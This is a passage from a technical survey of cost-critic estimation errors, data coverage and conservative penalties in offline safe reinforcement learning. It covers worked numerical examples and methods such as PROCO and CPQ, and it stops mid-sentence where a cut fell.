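Costs are rare in most logs, which tends to push the errors at dangerous pairs downwards before any selection takes place. Suppose 1% of recorded steps have a cost of 1, the rest have a cost of 0, and the critic can't distinguish between them. It then minimises its squared error on the immediate cost by predicting 0.01 at every step. This is 0.01 too high at each safe step and 0.99 too low at each dangerous one, even though the errors average zero over the whole log.

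An upward bias has the opposite effect. In the example with ten actions and a standard deviation of 2, selection lowers the estimate by 3.1, so raising all ten estimates by 3.1 would cancel the underestimate. Some offline methods deliberately raise the estimates for unfamiliar actions, and a large enough increase makes the critic overestimate the danger.

The figures for ten actions also assume that the errors are independent. In a neural network, similar actions usually have similar errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 1.54 to 0.77 standard deviations. With a correlation of 1 there is no selection bias, because the same error applies to every action and can't affect the choice. The chance that at least one of the ten dangerous actions passes the limit also falls, from 82% to 16%, but if one passes,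 all ten do.

The underestimate also depends on the Lagrange multiplier λ, because the policy maximises Q_r − λQ_c and so weights any error in the cost estimate by λ. Wu and colleagues therefore state their argument for a multiplier above zero. A heavier penalty on cost makes the cost estimate for the chosen action less reliable. For example, if ten actions have equal true costs, and their rewards and cost errors each have a standard deviation of 2, the chosen action's cost is underestimated by 1.4 on average when λ is 0.5, by 2.2 when λ is 1, and by 3.0 when λ is 4.

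Setting λ to zero offers little protection from cost errors, even though they then don't affect which action the policy picks. In the offline setting, λ reaches zero because the *estimated* cost has stayed below the limit, which an underestimate can cause even when the true cost is above it. The policy then pursues reward alone, which is especially risky when high reward in the log usually comes with high cost.

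Finally, the critic may overestimate the cost of an unseen action. The policy then avoids that action, so the error usually reduces reward at worst. Gao and colleagues add that overestimates spread less through training, because the policy tends not to choose the overestimated actions. Underestimates and overestimates therefore have different effects even if they start out equally common.

Avoiding untried actions can sometimes be harmful. Zhang and colleagues consider states in which the log contains no safe action, such as a vehicle already heading for a collision. Every recorded driver in that state may have crashed. An untried action might work, so it is a better choice than one that certainly fails. They therefore allow untried actions when they train the policy that takes over in an emergency.

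### Why a standard fix for reward makes cost worse

Reward critics have the opposite problem, because a policy that maximises estimated reward selects actions whose reward is overestimated. A common fix is to train two reward critics and use the smaller estimate. Applying the same rule to cost critics worsens the underestimation.

The following figures are for a policy that chooses among ten actions with equal true costs by picking the one with the lowest combined estimate. The critics' errors are normally distributed and independent across both actions and critics.

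| Cost estimate | Average underestimate for the chosen action, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One critic | 1.54 |
| Smaller of two critics | 1.87 |
| Larger of two critics | 0.67 |

If a programmer copies the reward code for the cost critic and still takes the smaller of two estimates, the result is worse than with a single critic. Published algorithms treat reward and cost differently. Wu and colleagues take the smaller of two estimates for reward only. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* takes the smaller for reward and the larger for hazard. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, train their cost critic, but not their reward critic, with deliberately pessimistic estimates.

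Taking the larger estimate reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Gao and colleagues tested this with a PID Lagrangian learner on two navigation tasks and found that some underestimation remained. They attribute this to the two networks staying correlated, so that they often make the same mistake. The table suggests correlation can't fully explain it, since even fully independent critics leave a shortfall of 0.67 standard deviations with ten actions to choose from.

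### Ranking and absolute level

An error of a given size also does more damage in a cost critic than in a reward critic. Maximising reward only requires identifying the best action. If the reward critic overestimates every action by 5, the best action still has the highest estimate. Wu and colleagues point out that errors matter more in cost estimates because the algorithm compares those estimates with a fixed limit.

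If the cost critic underestimates the cost of every action by 3, it still ranks the actions correctly by danger, and the slope that the policy follows is unchanged. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* formalizes this for its own method with a bound on the average distortion of the policy's update. It splits the critic's error into an average bias for each action and a random fluctuation around that bias. The bound depends on how much the bias varies between actions, and it is zero if the bias is the same for all of them.

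The algorithm adjusts λ, the weight on the cost penalty, by comparing the estimated cost with the limit. An underestimate can therefore lower λ when it should rise. If the true cost is just above the limit, even a tiny underestimate can do this.

If the cost limit is 10, the true cost is 10.1 and the critic estimates 9.9, a step size of 0.05 makes the multiplier λ fall by 0.005 per update when it should rise by 0.005. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed policy, the best value of λ is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds the limit and zero if it does not, so even a tiny error near the limit can switch λ between zero and infinity.

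A small, steady error does limited damage. As λ falls, the policy takes more risks and its estimated cost rises, until the estimate reaches the limit and λ stops falling. If training settles, the estimate stays at the limit of 10, and the true cost is 10 plus the size of the underestimate. A steady underestimate of 0.2 leads to a true cost of 10.2, which is a minor violation, and one of 3 leads to 13. An overestimate of 3 would leave the true cost at 7, which is safe but gives up some reward.

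The error rarely stays constant. A policy that takes more risks will often move towards actions the log covers less well. The critic's errors are larger there, so choosing actions for their low estimated cost tends to favor larger underestimates. The estimate can then stay under the limit while the true cost keeps rising.

An online learner that sets λ from measured cost is better protected. An underestimate would still distort its choice between actions, but the measured violations would raise λ.

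### Measurements from learners that were still collecting data

One can check a critic by running its policy many times and comparing the average cost with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lagrangian, which combines soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted cost. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within the cost limit. They plot the gap over training but do not give a number for it in the text.

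SAC-Lagrangian is off-policy, so it trains partly on old data. Gao and colleagues tested two methods that learn only from data the current policy has just collected: the PID Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They averaged the true cost over 1,000 episodes, which makes the comparison more reliable. If single-episode costs had a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 episodes would typically be off by about 1, and the average of 1,000 by about 0.3. They report consistent and significant underestimation for both methods in several environments, but again show the sizes only in plotted curves.

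The data for these two methods come from almost the same policy that the critic is evaluating, so untried actions can't be the main explanation for the underestimates. A cost critic can therefore underestimate cost even with fresh, relevant data.

This does not prove that selection causes the underestimation. A critic whose estimates start near zero will also underestimate cost in dangerous states until training raises those estimates, and Gao and colleagues note that starting values in high-cost regions are likely to be below the true cost. A higher estimate also does not always make a policy safer. When Gao and colleagues replaced their correction with a fixed addition to the cost, adding 5 led to more frequent violations than adding 3.

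Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, provide a third set of measurements and a partial counterexample. They compared critics' estimates with recorded evaluation runs on five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, using ten training runs per method. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost while the policies exceeded the limit. Later, the competing off-policy methods' estimates were either too high or unstable. These methods all raise cost estimates or avoid risk in some way, so the later overestimates don't contradict the argument about uncorrected critics. But once a correction is in place, a designer can't assume whether the critic will overestimate or underestimate cost.

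Li and colleagues attribute the early underestimates to the rarity of costs in these tasks, and think the underestimates are a bigger obstacle in them than the way the agent explores. Their explanation fits the earlier example of a critic that predicts 0.01 everywhere.

### Critics trained only on logged data

The learners in all three studies were still collecting data, which could expose their critics' mistakes. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied cost critics trained entirely on logged data. They aimed to train a policy offline and then improve it with a small amount of real interaction.

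The offline stage used Xu and colleagues' method, which raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. Most logged state-action pairs had zero cost, and the resulting critic predicted extremely low costs for most logged pairs and high costs for unfamiliar actions.

When the policy then began to interact with the simulator, it stayed close to what the log contained, because the critic overestimated the cost of unfamiliar actions. On BallCircle, a task in which a ball earns reward by circling an area, its cost remained far below the limit of 20, but its reward was low and barely improved. The policy did worse than one trained from scratch.

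Chen and colleagues then removed the penalty. They kept the policy fixed and retrained its critics on the same log, using the ordinary Bellman target plus a term that raises both reward and cost estimates where the policy is uncertain. The new estimates for unfamiliar actions tended to be over-optimistic. Their theory predicted that retraining would make the estimates more accurate, but it assumed a bounded density ratio between the policy and the data. They suggest that gaps in the data and the limits of the networks explain the discrepancy.

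This measurement is closer to the offline problem than the others, since training on the same log gave pessimistic estimates with the penalty and optimistic ones without it. But the finding covers value estimates in general, and Chen and colleagues do not say how much of the optimism was in the cost critic. They regard such optimism as a problem for a purely offline policy, but for their own purpose they welcome it in the early stages because it encourages the agent to try new actions whose outcomes will correct the estimates.

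They also compared the critics' estimates with simulated runs on BallCircle and CarRun, starting from both logged and random state-action pairs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which tests only whether a critic puts the pairs in the right order, so a cost critic that was too low by 3 everywhere would get a perfect score.

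## What the data must contain for a cost estimate to be right

Better training can remove part of a cost critic's error, but the rest would remain under any training method because the log lacks the information needed to estimate the cost correctly. An example with two imaginary roads shows why.

### Two roads with the same log

Roads A and B both lead to the blind bend at s2. On both roads, braking into the bend is safe and earns a reward of 5, accelerating earns 10, and leaving the road has a cost of 20. The only difference is that a vehicle that accelerates gets round the bend on road A but leaves the road on road B. Every recorded driver braked, so the two logs are identical.

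An offline algorithm uses only the log, so it returns the same policy for both roads. Suppose that policy accelerates with probability p. Ignoring the discount, its expected cost on road B is 20p. On road A, its expected reward is 5(1 − p) below that of the best policy, which always accelerates. If the cost limit is 10, p must be at most 0.5 to meet the limit on road B, so the loss of reward on road A is at least 2.5. If the limit is 1, p must be at most 0.05, and the loss is at least 4.75.

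A million more drives by the same drivers would not change these numbers. A perfect definition of cost would not help either. The algorithm may already assign a cost of 20 to leaving the road, but it can't predict from this data whether accelerating leads there.

Distinguishing the roads requires information from outside the log, such as a formula for tyre grip or an assumption that entering the bend slightly faster changes the outcome only slightly. Whenever a neural network generalises, its estimates depend on some assumption of this sort, but nobody chose or checked it.

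Always braking is safe on both roads, so this log supports a safe policy, but not a guarantee of both safety and the best possible reward. If the recorded drivers had all crashed in s2, as in the emergencies that Zhang and colleagues consider, the log would not support even a safe policy.

### Measuring coverage

Researchers measure how well a log supports a policy with a coverage coefficient, also called a concentrability coefficient. The simplest version is the largest density ratio at any state-action pair:

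C(π) = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / d_D(s,a).

In the earlier table, accelerating in a bend made up 2% of the data and 10% of the new policy's time, so the coefficient is 5. On roads A and B, the coefficient is infinite for any policy that ever accelerates in s2.

An algorithm can sometimes improve on the recorded policies even when the coefficient for the best possible policy is infinite. If some recorded drivers braked well and others steered well, an algorithm can combine the two and beat them all, even though the best possible policy does something that none of them tried. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that an infinite coefficient makes improvement impossible without further assumptions.

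One rare pair can make the largest ratio enormous. A milder measure, C₂(π), is the root-mean-square density ratio over the data, which is only 1.15 for the same table.

This milder coefficient also limits the error in a policy's cost. With density ratios as weights, the exact formula for that error becomes an average over the data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

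|J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × C₂(π) × (root-mean-square residual over the data).

In the earlier case, the residual was 0.1 in bends and zero on the straight, which gives a root-mean-square residual of 0.014. At γ = 0.99, the bound is therefore 100 × 1.15 × 0.014, or about 1.6, compared with an actual error of 1.0.

Some theorems require the log to cover every policy the algorithm might consider, while others require it to cover just one good policy. The first requirement is much harder to meet in practice. For example, if the permitted policies include every combination of steering and throttle, the log must contain crashes of every kind to cover them all.

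*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why data covering one good policy can be enough, using a choice between options with uncertain rewards. An algorithm that picks the option with the highest estimated reward can go wrong if any option has little data, so it needs good data on all of them. An algorithm that picks the option with the highest lower confidence limit falls short of the best option by at most the uncertainty in that best option's estimate.

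The cautious estimate of an action's cost is its upper confidence bound. Suppose the confidence interval for the cost of braking is 3 to 5, and the interval for accelerating, which has two recorded examples, is 1 to 25. If the cost limit is 10, the algorithm rejects accelerating because 25 exceeds the limit, and it can do so without more data about accelerating.

### Guarantees that need every policy covered

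*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gave an early guarantee for learning under a cost limit from logged data. In each round, its algorithm finds the best policy for the current multiplier λ, estimates that policy's cost from the log, and adjusts λ. It returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The mixture picks one policy at random before each drive and follows it throughout, so the limit applies to their average cost, and some of the policies may exceed it.

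To estimate cost, the algorithm uses fitted Q evaluation, which repeatedly fits the critic to Bellman targets for a fixed policy. The guarantee rests on two main assumptions:

- The log covers the pairs reached by any sequence of policies, including one that switches to a different policy at every step.
- The critic satisfies Bellman completeness. This means that applying the Bellman update to any function the critic can represent produces another function it can represent.

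With enough rounds of fitting, the error in a policy's estimated cost is then at most

γ^(1/2)/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × √β × ε,

where β is the coverage coefficient for sequences of policies and ε is the statistical error. Halving ε takes about four times as much data. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 995, and a β of 25 multiplies the error by another 5. The final policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most this amount plus a term that depends on how high the algorithm lets λ go.

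Le and colleagues give a bound on β that rests on two conditions. If the policy that produced the log takes every action with probability greater than 1/M in every state, and no policy can make any state more than L times as common as it is in the log, then β is at most L × M. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, β is finite only if the log includes every state-action pair a policy can reach. Le and colleagues leave out this requirement when they remark that β is finite in any such environment. Roads A and B, for example, have very few states, but β is infinite on both.

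Their example of what goes wrong without coverage is a "combination lock", an environment in which only one long sequence of actions leads to the important outcome. Drivers choosing at random between two actions at each step would complete a 20-step sequence about once in a million attempts, so a danger at the end of such a sequence would be missing from almost any log.

The experiments used logs with deliberate randomness. One task was an eight-by-eight grid of ice with holes, where falling into a hole incurred a cost of 1. The 5,000 recorded trajectories came from a shortest-path policy with random wrong moves added. The learned policy stayed within a cost limit of 0.1, which was about 75% of the recorded policy's cost, and its reward approached that of an online learner with no constraint. In a car-racing simulator, the log held about 1,500 drives by an agent that randomised its actions.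 The learned mixture of policies exceeded the braking limit in the first few rounds, but then met the limits on both braking and distance from the lane centre. Logs of ordinary human driving contain far fewer random mistakes.

*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) weakens both assumptions. It uses the milder coefficient C₂, and only for fixed policies instead of sequences of policies. It also replaces completeness, which can fail when the critic is given more capacity, with realisability, which requires only that the critic can represent each policy's true reward and cost. However, the method needs a set of candidate density ratios that includes the best policy's.

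They also assume that some policy beats the limit by a known margin φ per step. Their method then comes within roughly ε of the best reward and exceeds the limit by roughly ε at most, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of recorded transitions is at least a constant times

C₂² × log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ φ² ε²),

where N combines the number of constraints with the numbers of candidate policies, critics and density ratios. If the limit is 10 and the safest available policy has a cost of 8, the margin per step at γ = 0.99 is 0.02, and φ² in the denominator multiplies the data requirement by 2,500.

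According to Hong and colleagues, Le and colleagues' theorem requires 1/(1 − γ)⁶ times as much data, which is a trillion times as much at this discount factor. Differences of this size mostly show how loose such worst-case bounds are. The bounds are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for deciding how much data to collect.

The same amount of data, up to a constant, is enough to meet the limit exactly. The designer trains with a slightly stricter limit so that the remaining error does not push the cost over the real limit.

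Hong and colleagues still need data that cover every policy, because their algorithm must estimate the cost of each policy it passes through during training to adjust the multiplier λ. One of those policies may accelerate into blind bends, even if the final policy never would.

Their theorem also did not carry over to neural networks. The practical version of their method had normalised costs between 2.3 and 3.5 on four simulated robot tasks from the DSRL benchmark. The networks and the logs may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and training would not reveal it if they didn't.

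### Guarantees that need one policy covered

Later work removed the need for the data to cover every policy. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a guarantee when the log covers a single policy. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025), Ko, Tewari and Hong object that this method depends on a reference policy or on knowing the distribution of the data, and that it requires solving an optimisation problem with no efficient general solution.

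Their own algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids evaluating the intermediate policies separately. It learns a weight for each recorded pair, which stands in for the density ratio, together with the policy and the critic. A fixed cap on the weights prevents it from relying on pairs that are too rare in the log. If the log covers a best policy with a coefficient of at most C*, then the reward shortfall and the constraint violation, both measured per step, are at most about

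C* × √(log(N/δ)/n),

where n is the number of recorded transitions and N again counts the constraints and candidate functions. Doubling C* therefore requires four times as much data for the same accuracy.

The critic must still be able to represent certain combinations of reward and cost for every candidate policy. Ko and colleagues give an example where a weaker condition is not enough. The algorithm can choose a worse policy even though its candidates include the best policy, that policy's visitation distribution and the relevant optimal values.

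| Work | What the log must cover | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Every sequence of policies | Bellman completeness |
| Hong and colleagues | Every candidate policy | Realisable values for every policy, and a density ratio for the best one |
| *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* | One policy | A reference policy or knowledge of the data distribution |
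| Ko and colleagues | One best policy | Realisable values for every policy, and a known cap on the density ratio |

Satisfying the cost limit without any excess can require a log that covers more policies. For environments where transitions and rewards are linear in known features, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) proves near-optimal results when the log covers one policy, but assumes that the log covers two policies when no excess is allowed.

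This is consistent with the two-road argument. The theorem of Ko and colleagues applies on road B, because the best policy there brakes and the log covers it. On road A the best policy accelerates and the log does not cover it, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Since the logs are identical, no test of the log can show whether it covers the best policy. A designer has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the road or of how the drivers behaved.

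PDOCRL kept its normalised cost below 1 on all eight simulated robot tasks, with an average of 0.30. Its average reward was also only 0.30, and in four of the tasks it was 0.10 or less. Simply imitating the safe trajectories in the same logs gave an average reward of 0.52 at a cost of 0.82.

### Logs without accidents

Logs from the most dangerous systems tend to contain the fewest violations, because operators work to prevent accidents. In a log without violations, every recorded cost is zero, so a critic that predicts zero everywhere fits every Bellman target exactly. The multiplier λ then falls to zero, and the cost limit has no effect.

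Such logs can also contain states that only look safe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose supervisor stops it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and its own brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second each second, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the supervisor steps in 0.15 metres from a wall, the last recorded state has a cost of zero, even though the robot would certainly have hit the wall without the supervisor. That state is infeasible, like the speeding car's state in Zhang and colleagues' example.

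A different kind of critic can identify infeasible states. Let h(s) be positive if state s violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. The feasibility value function is the worst violation that still lies ahead under the safest possible policy:

V_h*(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t), starting from s_0 = s.

A state is feasible if this value is zero or less. With h equal to −1 in safe states and +1 in a collision, the value is −1 when the robot is a metre from the wall and +1 when it is 0.15 metres away. Unlike an ordinary cost critic, the feasibility value function indicates only whether a violation is avoidable, so it suits a constraint that allows no violations.

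Training uses a discounted recursion similar to the Bellman equation:

Q_h(s,a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h*(s')}, where V_h*(s') = min over a' of Q_h(s',a').

For a state t steps before an unavoidable collision, this gives −1 + 2γ^t. At γ = 0.99, the result is positive only if t is 68 or less, so an unavoidable collision further away would look avoidable. A discount factor closer to 1 raises this limit.

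The recursion still needs a positive h somewhere in the data. Without one, the learned value is −1 at every recorded state, including the robot's last state. Some recent feasibility methods keep this requirement. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, for example, assumes that the log contains both safe and unsafe trajectories.

### Generating the missing violations

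Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, brings in the missing information from a written description of the danger. It has three main steps.

PROCO first gives a large language model a description of the task, the robot's sensor readings and the safety rule, and has it write a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. It instructs the model to be cautious and also label states close to a violation as unsafe. PROCO then checks that the program flags all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If the program fails, the model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times.

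In one task, the rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program used that distance and flagged 2% of the safe log. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. PROCO accepted the third, which used 0.45 metres. In a walking task with a speed limit of 2.34, a 5% safety margin caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, because the sensors measure speed only at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step. The final program used a 15% margin.

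Second, PROCO trains several neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action. Starting from recorded states, it simulates the learned policy's actions with some noise added. It labels a simulated step as a violation if any of the five best networks predicts a state that the program flags.

Third, it relabels the log with the same program, then trains the feasibility critic on both the log and the simulated violations. The reward critic and the policy still learn only from recorded transitions.

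Marking a wider area as unsafe in the first step makes the second step easier, because it reduces the number of steps between an infeasible state and the violation. Prediction errors accumulate over simulated steps, and Xue and colleagues derive a bound in which the effect of these errors grows with that number. Their main experiments simulate only one step from each recorded state, so the networks rarely have to predict anything far from the recorded data.

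### How well it works

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing all unsafe data from the logs, except the 100 samples per task used to check the program. They divided each episode's cost by 10, so a normalised cost of 1 means ten unsafe steps. The figures are averages over the tasks for six existing methods, before and after adding PROCO.

| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Safe tasks out of 17 |
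|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 → 0.14 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 → 0.11 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 → 0.19 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 |
| CPQ | 0.39 → 0.09 | 17.58 → 4.33 | 1 → 4 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.43 → 0.33 | 8.66 → 3.08 | 1 → 2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.26 → 0.25 | 3.37 → 2.95 | 1 → 1 |

FISOR, which learns its policy by imitating recorded actions weighted by feasibility and reward, improved the most. Its original result shows that staying close to recorded actions is not enough when the log has no violations. CPQ, Xu and colleagues' method, raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, but it still had the highest cost of the six methods before PROCO.

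CCAC, another method that deliberately overestimates cost, had an average normalised cost of 12.55 without PROCO and was safe on three tasks. Xue and colleagues call it the least safe of the baselines in their main comparison. It looks this unsafe mostly because of one running task, where its cost was 97. Over the other sixteen tasks its average was about 7.3, compared with 10.4 for FISOR.

Safety improved, but reward fell sharply. With PROCO, FISOR's reward was 0.03 or less in six of the 17 tasks, so some of these policies may be safe mainly because they accomplish very little. It did better on two running tasks, with rewards of about 0.5 and no violations.

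Xue and colleagues also removed parts of the FISOR version one at a time:

| Version | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No simulated violations | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Log not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise in simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No request for a cautious program | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| Program not checked against data | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Simulated data also used for reward and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |

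In the second row, relabelling the log with the cautious program, without simulating anything, reduced FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27. Most of the benefit therefore came from labelling the dangerous states, and a smaller part came from the simulated violations.

The checks against data also mattered. Without them, the average cost was above the safe level, so the method does not work equally well when the data contain no accidents. This test removed both the 100 unsafe samples and the check on the safe log, so it does not isolate the contribution of the unsafe samples.

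Lengthening the simulations from one step to two raised the average cost to 0.87, and lengthening them to five raised it to 4.41. The increase occurred in the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict.

Restoring 10% of the original unsafe data to the log still left FISOR with an average cost of about 7 in each of three random selections, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO. The choice of whether to use PROCO became a trade-off between reward and safety only when the researchers restored all the unsafe data.

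In the two-road example, PROCO's written rule classifies leaving the road as dangerous, and its networks predict where an accelerating vehicle would go. If those predictions are wrong, the critic can still misestimate the cost. The rule must also refer to something the sensors detect, directly or indirectly. Xue and colleagues add that the method does not yet work with camera images and that language models can write faulty programs despite the checks.

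### Accidents with incomplete labels

Some logs contain accidents but little information about what caused them. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) addresses logs with no cost labels, only a small set of trajectories that someone has marked as bad. It trains a cost model to give these trajectories a higher total cost than the rest of the log, then trains a cost critic on the model's output. A designer no longer has to define the cost of each step, but still needs examples of unsafe behaviour.

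*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) studies logs in which a supervisor ends each drive at its first unsafe step. That step has a cost of 1, and all earlier steps have a cost of 0. If a driver's mistake came 50 steps before the violation, the critic has to carry the cost back through 50 bootstrapped predictions.

The method trains a model to predict, from the drive so far, whether it will end in a violation. The cost of each step is the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when the vehicle pulls out to overtake, that step gets a cost of 0.5. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the original total, even if the model predicts poorly.

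Gelo and colleagues prove that the new labels don't change a policy's expected total cost, so the best policy stays the same. Their proof concerns undiscounted totals. In a discounted critic, a cost counts for more when it is moved earlier. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 contributes 0.37, but moving half of it to step 50 raises the total contribution to 0.49. The new labels can also be negative when the predicted danger falls, which breaks the usual rule that costs are never negative.

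They tested the method on simulated highway driving and a robot arm avoiding a hazard, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. They report roughly five times fewer violations and no statistically significant loss of reward, but five training runs could be too few to detect a moderate loss. On the highway, a critic trained on the original labels predicted almost no cost until just before a collision, while with the new labels the predicted cost rose gradually as the vehicle approached traffic. The advantage persisted when they moved the stopping points by up to 15 steps or flipped the safety labels of 20% of the trajectories.

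The logs in these tests came from policies that ignored safety, so they contained plenty of violations. The method cannot create violations that are missing from a log, and Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same coverage requirements as other offline methods. It might still help with the robot at the wall if the operator recorded each emergency stop as a cost, because the stops would then mark the infeasible states that otherwise look safe in the log.

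## Raising the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions

Nobody can tell from the log of roads A and B whether accelerating into the blind bend is safe, but a designer can choose whether the critic should lean towards overestimating or underestimating the danger. If the critic's predicted cost for accelerating is above the limit, the policy brakes on both roads. It loses some reward on road A but avoids a crash on road B.

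Conservative cost penalties add a term to the critic's loss that raises its predicted cost for some state-action pairs, while the ordinary Bellman error keeps its predictions for the others near their usual values. The difficulty is deciding which predictions to raise and by how much.

### Reversing a penalty made for reward

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method from 2020, pushes down the predicted reward of actions that the current policy prefers and pushes up that of logged actions. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reversed the signs to get a cost critic that errs upwards. In their setting a catastrophic failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, so Q_c predicts the probability of failure (ignoring the discount). Their critic minimises

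½E[(Q_c − target)²] + α(E_log[Q_c] − E_π[Q_c]),

where E_log averages over logged actions, E_π averages over actions drawn from the current policy in the same states, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Write π_β(a|s) for the share of the recorded actions in state s that were a. For a critic stored as a table, the loss is lowest when

Q_c(s,a) = target + α(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1).

Suppose 90% of the recorded drivers in some state braked and 10% accelerated, while the policy does each half the time. The cost estimate for accelerating rises by 4α and the estimate for braking falls by 0.44α. The average over the policy's choices rises by 1.78α. This average never falls, whatever the policy, even when the estimate for a single action does.

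Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed the method for an agent that is still exploring. Before each step, the agent samples 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest predicted chance of failure, even if none passes the safety threshold. The lowest of 100 noisy estimates tends to be too low, so part of the increase in predicted risk offsets a bias that the safety check creates.

They also prove a bound on the new policy's probability of failure after each update:

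κ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2d) × γm/(1 − γ)².

Here κ is the allowed probability, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and d limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much more dangerous an action is than the old policy's usual behaviour, and m is the largest average value of that extra danger in any state. A large enough Δ brings the bound below κ. But the paper assumes only that m is at most 2, and with γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, Δ would then have to exceed 28, while the critic's output can't exceed 1. The bound therefore can't fall below κ unless the policy changes very slowly or m is far smaller than 2. The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes passes the threshold, which the practical version doesn't ensure.

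In experiments on five simulated tasks, including mazes with traps, a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Some of the earlier methods also ended up with almost no failures, but they took longer to get there.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw quite a few failures when they set the allowed probability of failure to zero. They attribute these to the critic's errors early in training, and the average failure rate dropped below the specified level after about 500 episodes. An offline learner can't run new episodes to correct its critic.

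### Penalising only the unfamiliar actions

Reversing CQL can raise the predicted cost of safe, familiar actions when the policy already chooses well. If half of the recorded drivers braked, half accelerated, and the policy always makes the safe choice to brake, the formula above raises the predicted cost of braking by α. Xu and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Their method, Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ), first looks for unfamiliar actions and then raises the predicted cost of only those.

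Another reason for developing CPQ was that, in the naive offline approach, the cost limit can conflict with the rule that keeps the policy close to the log if the log mixes safe and unsafe drivers. If half the drivers have a cost of 20 and the other half a cost of 80, a policy that matches the mixture has a cost of about 50. Deleting the unsafe drivers solves that problem but also removes their high-reward transitions, some of which may be harmless. Instead of that rule, CPQ uses its cost critic to keep the policy away from actions the data don't support.

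The cost critic minimises

E[(Q_c − target)²] − α E[Q_c(s,a)], with a drawn from ν(·|s),

where ν is the distribution of the actions that CPQ has flagged as unfamiliar. To find them, Xu and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on the log before any policy training begins. This is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a state and action into a short code, in the form of a normal distribution with some mean and spread, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and a sample of the code. Training also pulls the codes of logged actions towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

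At each training step, CPQ samples several actions from the policy, encodes them and measures the KL divergence between each code and the standard normal. It flags an action if the divergence exceeds a threshold. For a one-number code with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A code with standard deviation 1 scores 4.5 if its mean is 3 and 0.125 if its mean is 0.5. The score is an imperfect measure of familiarity because it also rises when the standard deviation is very small. A code with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 is at the centre of the distribution but scores 1.8, more than a code with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The encoder also wasn't trained on unfamiliar actions, so its codes for them, like the critic's predictions, depend on how each network generalises.

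The strength α adjusts automatically, growing while the average predicted cost of the flagged actions is below 1.5 times the cost limit and shrinking once the average is above that level. With a limit of 30, the target is 45. The average can reach this target while some flagged actions still look safe. For example, two actions with predicted costs of 80 and 10 average 45.

The next step protects the reward critic. In its Bellman target, CPQ replaces the predicted reward of any next action that fails the cost test with zero:

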